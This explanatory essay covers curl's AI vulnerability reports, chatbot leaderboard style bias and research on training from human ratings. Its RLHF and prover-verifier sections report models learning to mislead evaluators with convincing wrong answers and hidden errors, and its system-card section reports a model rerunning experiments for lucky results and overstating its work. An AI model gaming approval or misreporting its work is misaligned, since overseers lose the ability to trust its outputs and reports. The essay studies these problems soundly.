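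Stenberg says made-up reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, yet many users still believe they are a problem for curl, as they were a year earlier. He knew about the change because his team had kept checking the content of reports. If the team had rejected everything that sounded like AI, it could not have noticed the improvement. Similarly, the manager in Dreyfuss and Raux's model stops using an AI and so never learns that it is useful.

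### Better reports or a more lenient reviewer

The evidence suggests that the team became harder to persuade, so leniency probably doesn't explain the rise in the share of confirmed reports. In April, the team confirmed one vulnerability and then decided it was only a bug. Another submitter disputed curl's refusal to list a bug as a vulnerability, and in June MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes, agreed with curl. Later in the year, curl raised the standard for its lowest severity level.

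The curl project received twice as many reports and confirmed three times as large a share of them, which means about six times as many real vulnerabilities. Ending the bounty probably removed some careless submitters, which would raise the share of good reports even if AI had not improved, but it would not create new discoveries. Developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. This was an informal poll, and people who had noticed a change were more likely to answer, but curl's policy cannot explain the trend in other projects.

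The remaining explanations for the improvement in reports are better AI and better use of it. Stenberg's figures do not show how much each contributed, because submitters rarely say which model or tool they used. But most submitters had never reported anything to curl before, so the improvement cannot have come mainly from the same people learning from their mistakes. The tools were probably doing more of the checking that earlier submitters had skipped.

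Stenberg's opinion of AI-assisted reports changed before most of the reports improved. He praised Rogers's findings only five months after saying he had not seen one valid AI-assisted report. Better tools may explain some of that change, but much of it probably came from seeing what AI could do when more capable people used it. The change in spring 2026 was different because the typical submission had improved by then.

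### One scan by Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organisations could use it at first. Stenberg accepted an offer of access but never received it. Someone else ran the model on curl and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

After several hours of checking, the curl team confirmed one of the reported vulnerabilities, which was of low severity (*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Three of the others described limitations that curl's documentation already covered, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also explained about twenty other bugs, with hardly any mistakes. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing".

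A single scan of curl is weak evidence for that. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easiest flaws were gone, and even a much better model might have found few new ones. Stenberg acknowledged this, and also that Mythos might be better on other software.

The June release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, including one that dated from 2001. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that a community effort found them after the Mythos result. This partly supports Stenberg, because other people and tools found flaws that the scan had missed, but it does not show what Mythos could have found with more runs or different instructions.

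In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new OSS Scanner reported a much more serious flaw. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. According to Stenberg, curl had published only two other "high"-severity vulnerabilities since 2021. Anthropic does not appear to say which model the scanner uses, so the discovery does not settle the argument about Mythos. But it shows that a verdict on AI tools based on one disappointing scan can quickly become outdated.

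### Real bugs, mistaken for vulnerabilities

Curl then joined the scanner programme, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner did very well at finding defects, since 41 of its 45 findings identified something that needed fixing, but poorly at recognising which were vulnerabilities. About 43% of ordinary submissions earlier in 2026 were bugs that submitters had presented as vulnerabilities, roughly half the scanner's share.

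The completely wrong finding was also dangerous, because its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A maintainer who had learned that these reports were usually right, and stopped checking them, could have applied the fix and made curl less secure.

The 11% partly reflects curl's higher standard, because the team now dismisses some unlikely problems that it would once have rated as low-severity vulnerabilities. The scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings as low severity and listed another 23 as ordinary bugs. Most of the disagreement was therefore over whether a minor problem counted as a vulnerability at all.

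The boundary is difficult because it depends on how people use the software. AI tools often find combinations of settings that cause a real malfunction but that nobody is likely to use. Others find behaviour that the documentation already warns about. Stenberg points out that human reporters also misjudge the boundary. His own team changed its mind about a case in April. His October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describe the typical report as "Polished, professional, often wrong about security".

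These mistakes are substantive, because security teams around the world have to assess and update their software each time a vulnerability is published. But the mistakes show a weakness in judging consequences, which is a different skill from finding faults in code. Someone who dismissed the scanner because only 11% of its claims held up would have left 36 real bugs unfixed.

### The cost of long reports that are right

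Accurate reports have not made the team's work easier. In December 2025, Stenberg complained of a 736-line report that could have been summarised in 20 lines (*Daniel's week* of December 27, 2025). By October 2026, every report ran to hundreds of lines, often with repetition. A report's length is a poor guide to whether it is correct, but someone still has to read it.

According to the October slides, the work takes "hours to days per issue", and better reports take longer. The team can reject a false report as soon as it finds that a function does not exist. For a correct report, it must confirm the problem, judge its severity, write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and prepare a public explanation. The fix is usually quick. AI tools can suggest one, but most of the scanner's findings still needed human work to repair.

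Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take

3,560 × 0.5 = 1,780 hours

The company put the cost of that labour at $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan, before anyone had fixed anything.

In May, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. Curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July so its maintainers could rest. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity problems publicly, where others can help assess them. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws, a risk the team accepted because it could no longer keep up.

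Stenberg now asks submitters to begin with a short, human-written paragraph explaining the problem and the harm it could do. Someone who cannot write this does not understand the flaw well enough to report it. He also asks for a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem. Making one used to be among the hardest parts of a report, but AI tools now often do it well. The team could only read the debugger log in the HTTP/3 report, but it can run a reproducer and see whether it works, however convincing the report sounds. A working reproducer confirms that the software misbehaves, but the team still has to decide whether this puts anyone at risk.

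## Human approval as the score: chatbot leaderboards and training on ratings

The curl team corrected its impression of AI reports by checking each one. Most people who rate chatbot answers check very little, yet developers use these ratings to rank and train models. A model can therefore rank higher because its answers look good, without being more capable. Training on ratings can also teach a model to produce answers that people approve of, whether or not those answers are correct.

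### How votes become scores

The best-known ranking of chatbots comes from Arena, a website that launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. They do not have to know the subject or check the answers.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Each chatbot has a single strength, and the gap between two strengths determines how often one beats the other. If p is the chance that model A beats model B,

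ln(p / (1 − p)) = strength of A − strength of B

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a model whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's wins 73% of the time. The site chooses the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models that were never paired with each other if both were paired with some of the same models.

This strength reflects everything that makes people vote for a model. Correct answers increase it, but so may longer and better-looking ones.

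### Holding style constant

In 2024, when the research group LMSYS ran the site, the small model GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high and Claude surprisingly low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adds four terms to the formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = strength of A − strength of B + c₁ × length + c₂ × headings + c₃ × lists + c₄ × bold text

Each feature enters as a relative difference between the two answers, which LMSYS then rescales:

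difference = (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

The length difference is only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The values c₁ to c₄ measure how strongly each feature affects votes, and the method estimates them at the same time as the models' strengths.

An example with invented numbers shows how a model can lose its lead. Suppose models A and B are compared 100 times, and the only style feature is which answer is longer.

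| | Battles | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| B's answer is longer | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| A's answer is longer | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| All battles | 100 | 55 (55%) |

B wins 55% of the votes, so the plain method ranks it above A. But both models do better when they write the longer answer, and B usually does. If s is B's lead in strength and c is the advantage of the longer answer, the first two rows give

s + c = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

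s − c = ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62

Solving these gives c = 0.51 and s = −0.11. If the answers were equally long, B would win only 47% of the time, so style control ranks it below A.

In the real votes, length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When two models are equally strong, the longer answer wins about 56% of the votes if the rescaled length difference is one unit, which is usually one standard deviation.

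That advantage is small in a single vote but large on a crowded leaderboard. On the standard Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a model that always had this advantage would gain about 43 points. In an example ranking that LMArena's *Arena-Rank* calculates from votes released in July 2025, only 37 points separate second place from tenth.

#### Which models moved

Style control changed the 2024 ranking considerably. LMSYS also reported results for harder requests alone.

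| Model | All requests, plain rank | All requests, style control | Hard requests, plain rank | Hard requests, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

Models can share a rank when there are too few votes to separate them. Two small models were level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the correction and well below it afterwards. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose "substantially", but its figures show no change overall and a gain of one place on hard requests.

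A model's corrected rank depends on which features the analysts count as style. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length, to 8th when it controlled only for formatting, and to 10th when it controlled for both. Long answers tend to have more lists and headings. Without length in the formula, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031, probably because it included some of the effect of length.

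### When detail is real quality

Style control can also over-correct. In the example, some of B's answers may have been longer because they contained more correct and useful information. Voters would then have been right to prefer them, and the correction would wrongly discount those votes. LMSYS points to reasoning questions, where an answer that explains each step may be both longer and better.

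The formula cannot distinguish these cases because nobody assigned the lengths at random. LMSYS acknowledges this and said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials. Steyvers and colleagues set the length of explanations in their study and found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Some of the advantage that long answers have in Arena's votes is therefore probably undeserved, but nobody knows how much.

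Another way around the problem is to collect ratings of answers with known flaws. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge such answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors, so surface flaws counted for more than substantive errors in this study.

### Llama 4 Maverick

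In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena. The announcement, which Willison quotes, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users who tried the version Meta had released noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard answers.

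The experimental version ranked fifth with style control. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the released version ranked 32nd on 12 April. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

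Someone who judged the released model by the second-place ranking would have badly overestimated it. In a test of understanding long stories, the released model scored 28.1% on texts of 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. The 32nd-place ranking was also an imprecise measure of ability. According to The Decoder, the scores were often close together, and the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

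Style control lowered the experimental version of Maverick by only three places, so length and formatting probably do not explain most of its lead over the released version. Tone may explain some of the rest. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of Arena answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When the researchers also controlled for tone and emoji, the experimental Maverick fell and Claude 3.7 rose.

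Emoji had almost no effect on votes once the formula accounted for length, formatting and tone (a coefficient of −0.004). They were perhaps the most noticeable feature of Maverick's answers, but they do not seem to have won it votes. The figures for tone have the same weakness as those for length, since a friendly answer may also be a better one. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues think is because users sometimes ask for a harsh tone, with requests such as "Roast me".

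Artificial Analysis, which publishes a different ranking, initially underrated the Llama 4 models because it did not accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". After it began accepting them, the score of Scout, the smaller model, rose from 36 to 43, and Maverick's from 49 to 50.

### How Arena ranks models now

Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy in force since April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

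Developers may still test several variants privately before choosing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, criticized this practice. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the resulting bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. New votes correct the score of a variant that won by luck, but not the score of one that won because voters like its style.

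Style control is still part of the system, and *Arena-Rank* includes the code for it. But the search leaderboard went back to the plain formula by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. This shows a limit of the method, which estimates one average effect for each feature even if some users want detail and others want a quick answer.

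In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it interrupts with a comparison between two models. These voters tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

Arena has also begun to rank models partly by what users do. Its leaderboard for AI agents, which started in June 2026, uses signs such as whether people download the files an agent makes or ask it to try again. Scores based on behaviour can also mislead. Until the end of September, one score measured how well a model fixed its mistakes after users corrected it, so a model earned no credit for avoiding mistakes and had more chances to do well if it made many.

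### Training a model on approval

Human ratings have a larger effect when developers train models on them. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The first model then generates many new answers, and training adjusts it to produce more answers like those the reward model scores highly. Developers use a reward model because having people rate every answer would cost too much.

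If raters overlook certain mistakes, the reward model will not learn to penalize them. The model in training can then earn a higher reward by making its mistakes harder to notice, even if it makes just as many.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, without telling the models to deceive anyone, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared each model before and after RLHF on two tasks, asking people to judge answers to 250 questions from each task.

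In the question-answering task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators could also read the passage, and they had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students.

In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

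Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
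| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved of their answers more often. The evaluators' false positive rate, in the third column, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. A developer who relied on these evaluators would have concluded that all three models had improved.

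In the first row, people also seem to have become worse at recognising right answers. More accepted wrong answers raise both approval and mistakes, while more rejected right answers raise mistakes but lower approval. If the model's accuracy did not change at all, then

extra wrong answers accepted − extra right answers rejected = 6.0 points

extra wrong answers accepted + extra right answers rejected = 15.6 points

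This gives 10.8 points for wrong answers accepted and 4.8 points for right answers rejected, both as shares of all answers. In the other two rows, the same calculation gives almost no change in how often right answers were rejected, so nearly all the damage there came from accepting wrong answers.

Lack of effort does not explain the results. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people.

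#### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before RLHF, the question-answering model's errors were often easy to spot. It might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or invent evidence unrelated to its choice. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but the evidence supported its answer. It also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong choice, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

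The programs changed in a similar way. Evaluators often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its wrong programs also had fewer functions and a more tangled structure, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied more on tests. They usually used only three to five simple tests, and the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of them.

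In one case, both versions of the model failed the same problem. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its tidy layout let evaluators find the mistake in a small function. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, but its errors were harder to find, so it passed every test the evaluators wrote and looked correct.

Training had removed surface flaws that were useful evidence. Evaluators can see that an answer may be wrong when its argument contradicts itself. They lost that sign once the model stopped contradicting itself but remained just as inaccurate.

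#### Real improvement that evaluators missed

Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the models on correctness alone, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed all the official tests. These models did become more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had after training on imitations of human judgment.

On the questions, training on correctness did not reward the model for better explanations, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to choose "unsure". Approval therefore rose for models that had barely improved but hardly changed for models that had actually improved. On the programs, which evaluators could run, training on correctness made evaluators more confident and better calibrated.

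#### How far the result carries

The programming experiment is less typical of RLHF than the others. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest official tests. This gave the model little incentive to pass the other 32 or so, and it unsurprisingly did not learn to. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with human verdicts (0.59) was also close to the correlation between evaluators (0.63). The results for questions do not have this weakness because both reward models were trained on real human judgments.

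The models had about 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the effect may be different today. But the mechanism requires only that raters miss some errors, and stronger models are used for tasks where errors are harder to find. More time would probably help raters catch errors. Several people working without a time limit produced the official answers to the questions, and each programming problem had an average of 34 official tests.

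### Correct solutions that people could not follow

Training a model on correctness avoids rewarding it for fooling people, but it can make the model's work harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this at OpenAI with primary-school maths problems. They took a model from the GPT-4 family that had learned from human-written solutions and trained it further, rewarding only correct final answers.

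As training made the model much more accurate, it began solving each problem in several different ways and at greater length. Late in training, the text was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. People took longer to judge these solutions than those from before the training, and made nearly twice as many mistakes.

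A reader without the answer key could easily have thought the later model was worse at math. The experiment measured only how often people judged correctly, so it does not show that they generally underrated the model. The strange style also caused the greatest loss on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking mattered most.

The 45-second limit makes the effect look larger than it would be for a reader with more time, who could solve a primary-school problem themselves. On harder problems, a reader may be unable to do that even with more time.

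#### Training solutions to be checkable

To make the solutions easier to follow, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between two models. A large "prover" writes solutions, and a small "verifier", trained with about a thousandth as much computing power, predicts whether they are right. The prover must convince the verifier in both of its roles, with correct solutions when it is "helpful" and incorrect ones when it is "sneaky".

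The training runs in rounds. The verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using known answers. The prover then practises both roles against it. In the next round, a fresh verifier also learns from the prover's latest tricks, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. The prover's reward for each solution depends on the verifier's score relative to its average for that problem and role:

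- if the score is above average and the solution fits the role, reward = score − average
- if the score is above average but the solution does not fit the role, reward = −(score − average)
- if the score is average or below, reward = −1

The helpful prover can therefore get a positive reward only if its solution is both correct and convincing. Because the verifier has seen many convincing wrong solutions, the prover has to write correct ones so that the verifier can recognise them as correct.

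Although the training used no human ratings, it also helped people judge the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds, until they did as well as they had with the original model. By then, the prover was much better at maths than the original model.

OpenAI gives an example problem in which Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The original model solved it in two dense sentences. After five rounds of training, the prover stated Aliya's age, then worked out Shawna's and then the father's, introducing each step with a short sentence. Some readers would find this wordy for such an easy problem, but the extra length lets them check each step separately.

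When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard for people to follow. When the verifier was ten thousand times smaller, training became unstable and produced weak provers that were also hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a large one makes mistakes that the sneaky prover can easily predict.

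The game also trains a model to hide errors. In an early round, the sneaky prover wrote that five times nine is 36, which most readers would notice. Two rounds later, it gave Shawna's age as three times five instead of three times three and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. People judged the sneaky solutions less accurately as the rounds went on, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study was a pilot with design flaws.

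#### The cost in accuracy

The checkable model was less accurate than the one trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". According to OpenAI, the checkable model improved half as much as the other. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their final accuracies as about 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the other. These figures together imply that the original model solved about 40% of the problems.

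The 60% figure does not measure how much maths the model could do, because the model had to find an answer and make it easy to check in the same piece of text. Kim and Lee separated these jobs by training one model only to solve problems, then training a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and it lost reward if it made a wrong answer look convincing.

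| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only to be right | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both right and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost all of the loss in accuracy. Kim and Lee's models were much weaker than OpenAI's, and the single model in the last row may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. The translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured during training, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge them more accurately.

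## Experts' estimates of AI ability in safety decisions and forecasts

The raters in those experiments had between 45 seconds and ten minutes to judge an answer. Researchers and engineers who use AI models all day have much more evidence, and their opinions sometimes help decide whether a company treats a model as dangerous. But long experience of a model's failures may also bias their estimates.

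### The argument that experts fixate on flaws

A software engineer made this argument in an online essay in September 2026. The essay opens with an imaginary creative writing professor who has only brief, kind remarks about his eight weakest students but complains about the best one at such length that his wife has to ask whether this student is any good.

The essay applies the idea to AI in three steps:

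1. As models improve, experienced users pay more attention to the flaws that remain.
2. They therefore give the models too little credit for what they have gained.
3. They therefore also expect too little of future models.

The essay's evidence is mostly the engineer's personal experience. The engineer used to think that language models would stall, but changed their mind as they found fewer failures. They also describe expert colleagues, some very skilled with AI tools, who still argue that AI will not replace human engineers within ten years. The essay's only test is one puzzle, which an older Claude model handled badly and a newer one handled well.

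The first two steps could be right even for a user who counts failures fairly. On the test-scoring curve given earlier, the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. A model with ability 2 succeeds at tasks of difficulty 1 about 73% of the time. If a new model has ability 3, and so its user gives it tasks of difficulty 2, it also succeeds about 73% of the time. The user sees failures as often as before and may conclude that little has changed.

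The third step needs a further assumption. Suppose that

perceived ability = true ability − discount for flaws

A user who applies the same discount to every model underrates them all but still sees the true rate of improvement. Progress looks slower than it is only if the discount grows as models improve. The professor's story suggests that it does, but the engineer has no measurements of this.

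The colleagues could also be right. Some of the flaws in the essay are surface flaws, such as failing a task after acing a very similar one. Others, such as inventing requirements or disobeying instructions, could prevent a model from replacing an engineer.

### Asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has used its employees' opinions in formal decisions about risk. With each major model it publishes a system card, a document describing its tests and conclusions. The cards for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had a section on a staff survey.

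Anthropic's employee survey mattered most for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The company wanted to know whether the model could automate research in fields where very fast progress might threaten international security, including AI itself. Recent models had passed most of its automated tests, so the tests were little help by then. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey, which covered 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

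The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven of the 16 people chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly, so the survey found only 15 people who put the chance below 50%.

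METR objected most strongly to using the survey as a main input and to its answer options. All 16 employees would have ticked the same box whether they thought the chance was 1% or 40%. The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's opening line described it as a main input in deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the table with the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

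The follow-up had a similar weakness because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a high risk, although some of the other eleven may also have misread the question. The conversations could therefore lower the overall estimate but not raise it. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

The employees also gave widely different estimates of how much the model raised their productivity, from 30% to 700%. Their jobs differ, but it is hard to believe that all of these figures were accurate.

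METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on evidence other than the survey. It had tested the model itself, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. The survey could have given the same result for a considerably more capable model.

#### Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a survey of 18 people about its much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic held no follow-up discussions with the participants, but suspected that these would have lowered the numbers, as they had the previous time.

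About 28% of this group gave the model at least an even chance, compared with 31% of the earlier group who initially gave Opus 4.6 at least the same odds. If the flaw-fixation argument is right, expectations rise as fast as the models improve, which would produce roughly this result. But the samples are tiny and the two questions may have differed, so this is only weak evidence.

Participants said the model was worse than a junior colleague at managing a vague, week-long task, understanding the organisation's priorities, checking its own work and following instructions. They also criticised its taste and its handling of evidence. Anthropic treated the survey as consistent with its decision that the model was below the threshold. It based that decision mainly on the company's daily experience of using the model, as judged by the official responsible for its safety policy.

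To explain that judgment, Anthropic published examples of failures. In one, the model wrote a long tutorial with interactive figures about adapting software to a different chip. The user found many errors, and a requested "triple-check" turned up four more, including a function that did not exist. In another, an employee asked whether Anthropic's software interface would accept two user messages in a row. The model confidently gave two contradictory explanations and ran a test only when told to. In a third, the model reran identical code in about 160 further experiments, mostly to get a lucky speed measurement.

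These were substantive errors, and the tutorial's polished appearance would have led a reader to overrate it. Anthropic does not believe better prompting would fix such problems in general, and several of its employees had been working on them full-time for months. By contrast, a new prompt removed the black squares from GPT-5's PDFs. Anthropic found its examples by searching reports of problems, so they show how the model fails but not how often. There is also no matching list of mistakes by junior researchers.

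#### How much faster the staff felt

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much Mythos Preview raised their productivity, and the average answer was about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that, taken literally, this would mean the company gains as much from the model as it would if every technical employee worked four hours for each hour they work now.

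Anthropic did not think that its research was progressing four times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. It estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the observed gain in productivity. If progress follows a simple power law,

pace of progress = productivity^k

then doubling the pace at a fortyfold gain requires a k of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 30%. The formula is an assumption made here for illustration. It shows how little the decision depended on whether employees felt twice or six times as productive.

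Some employees also seem to have overrated the model. In the first weeks of internal use, several said it had made a major research contribution on its own. Each time Anthropic investigated, the contribution was real but smaller or different than first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. Anthropic acknowledges that it looked mainly at positive claims. As with the Opus 4.6 survey, its investigations could correct overestimates but would not have found underestimates.

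### What the newer system cards rely on

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, lists no staff survey in its section on automated research. Staff impressions from daily use still matter most, but readers can no longer see how many people shared them or how sure they were. According to the card, the model often states guesses as facts when it could easily check them, exaggerates how complete its work is, and ignores key instructions, but the card quotes no examples.

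The card adds a test called CoBench. Anthropic gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the real cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, although employees had found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suspects that the test was misleading, partly because Mythos 5.1 tended to investigate more briefly. That may be right, but it shows that people still need to use judgment when a test result conflicts with their experience.

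The card also reports tests by METR and a trend line that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 was particularly impressive at training a small language model, an exercise that gave it clear and frequent feedback. It was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments.

#### Disagreement about the pace of research

A model also crosses Anthropic's threshold if AI causes a dramatic acceleration in AI research, which the company takes to mean a sustained doubling of the pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes METR's 11-week investigation of this, which included internal data and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace,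 depending on the analysis.

At the central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, AI would account for 80% of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is below the threshold, but the range extends well above it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

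In November, Anthropic decided that its next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejects that decision, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier. METR (2026) had tested the model in September and thought it probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

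This disagreement is about how to estimate AI's ability at research as a whole from its impressive results on checkable tasks, not about surface flaws.

### Forecasts that expected slower progress

A forecast with a date can be scored, unlike an opinion about what a model could do with better tools. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people, including experts in each subject and superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records. By late 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports the average probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

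| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, since a general improvement in language models raises all the scores together, so it is safer to treat them as one large surprise than as four. If they had been independent, the experts' figures would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000.

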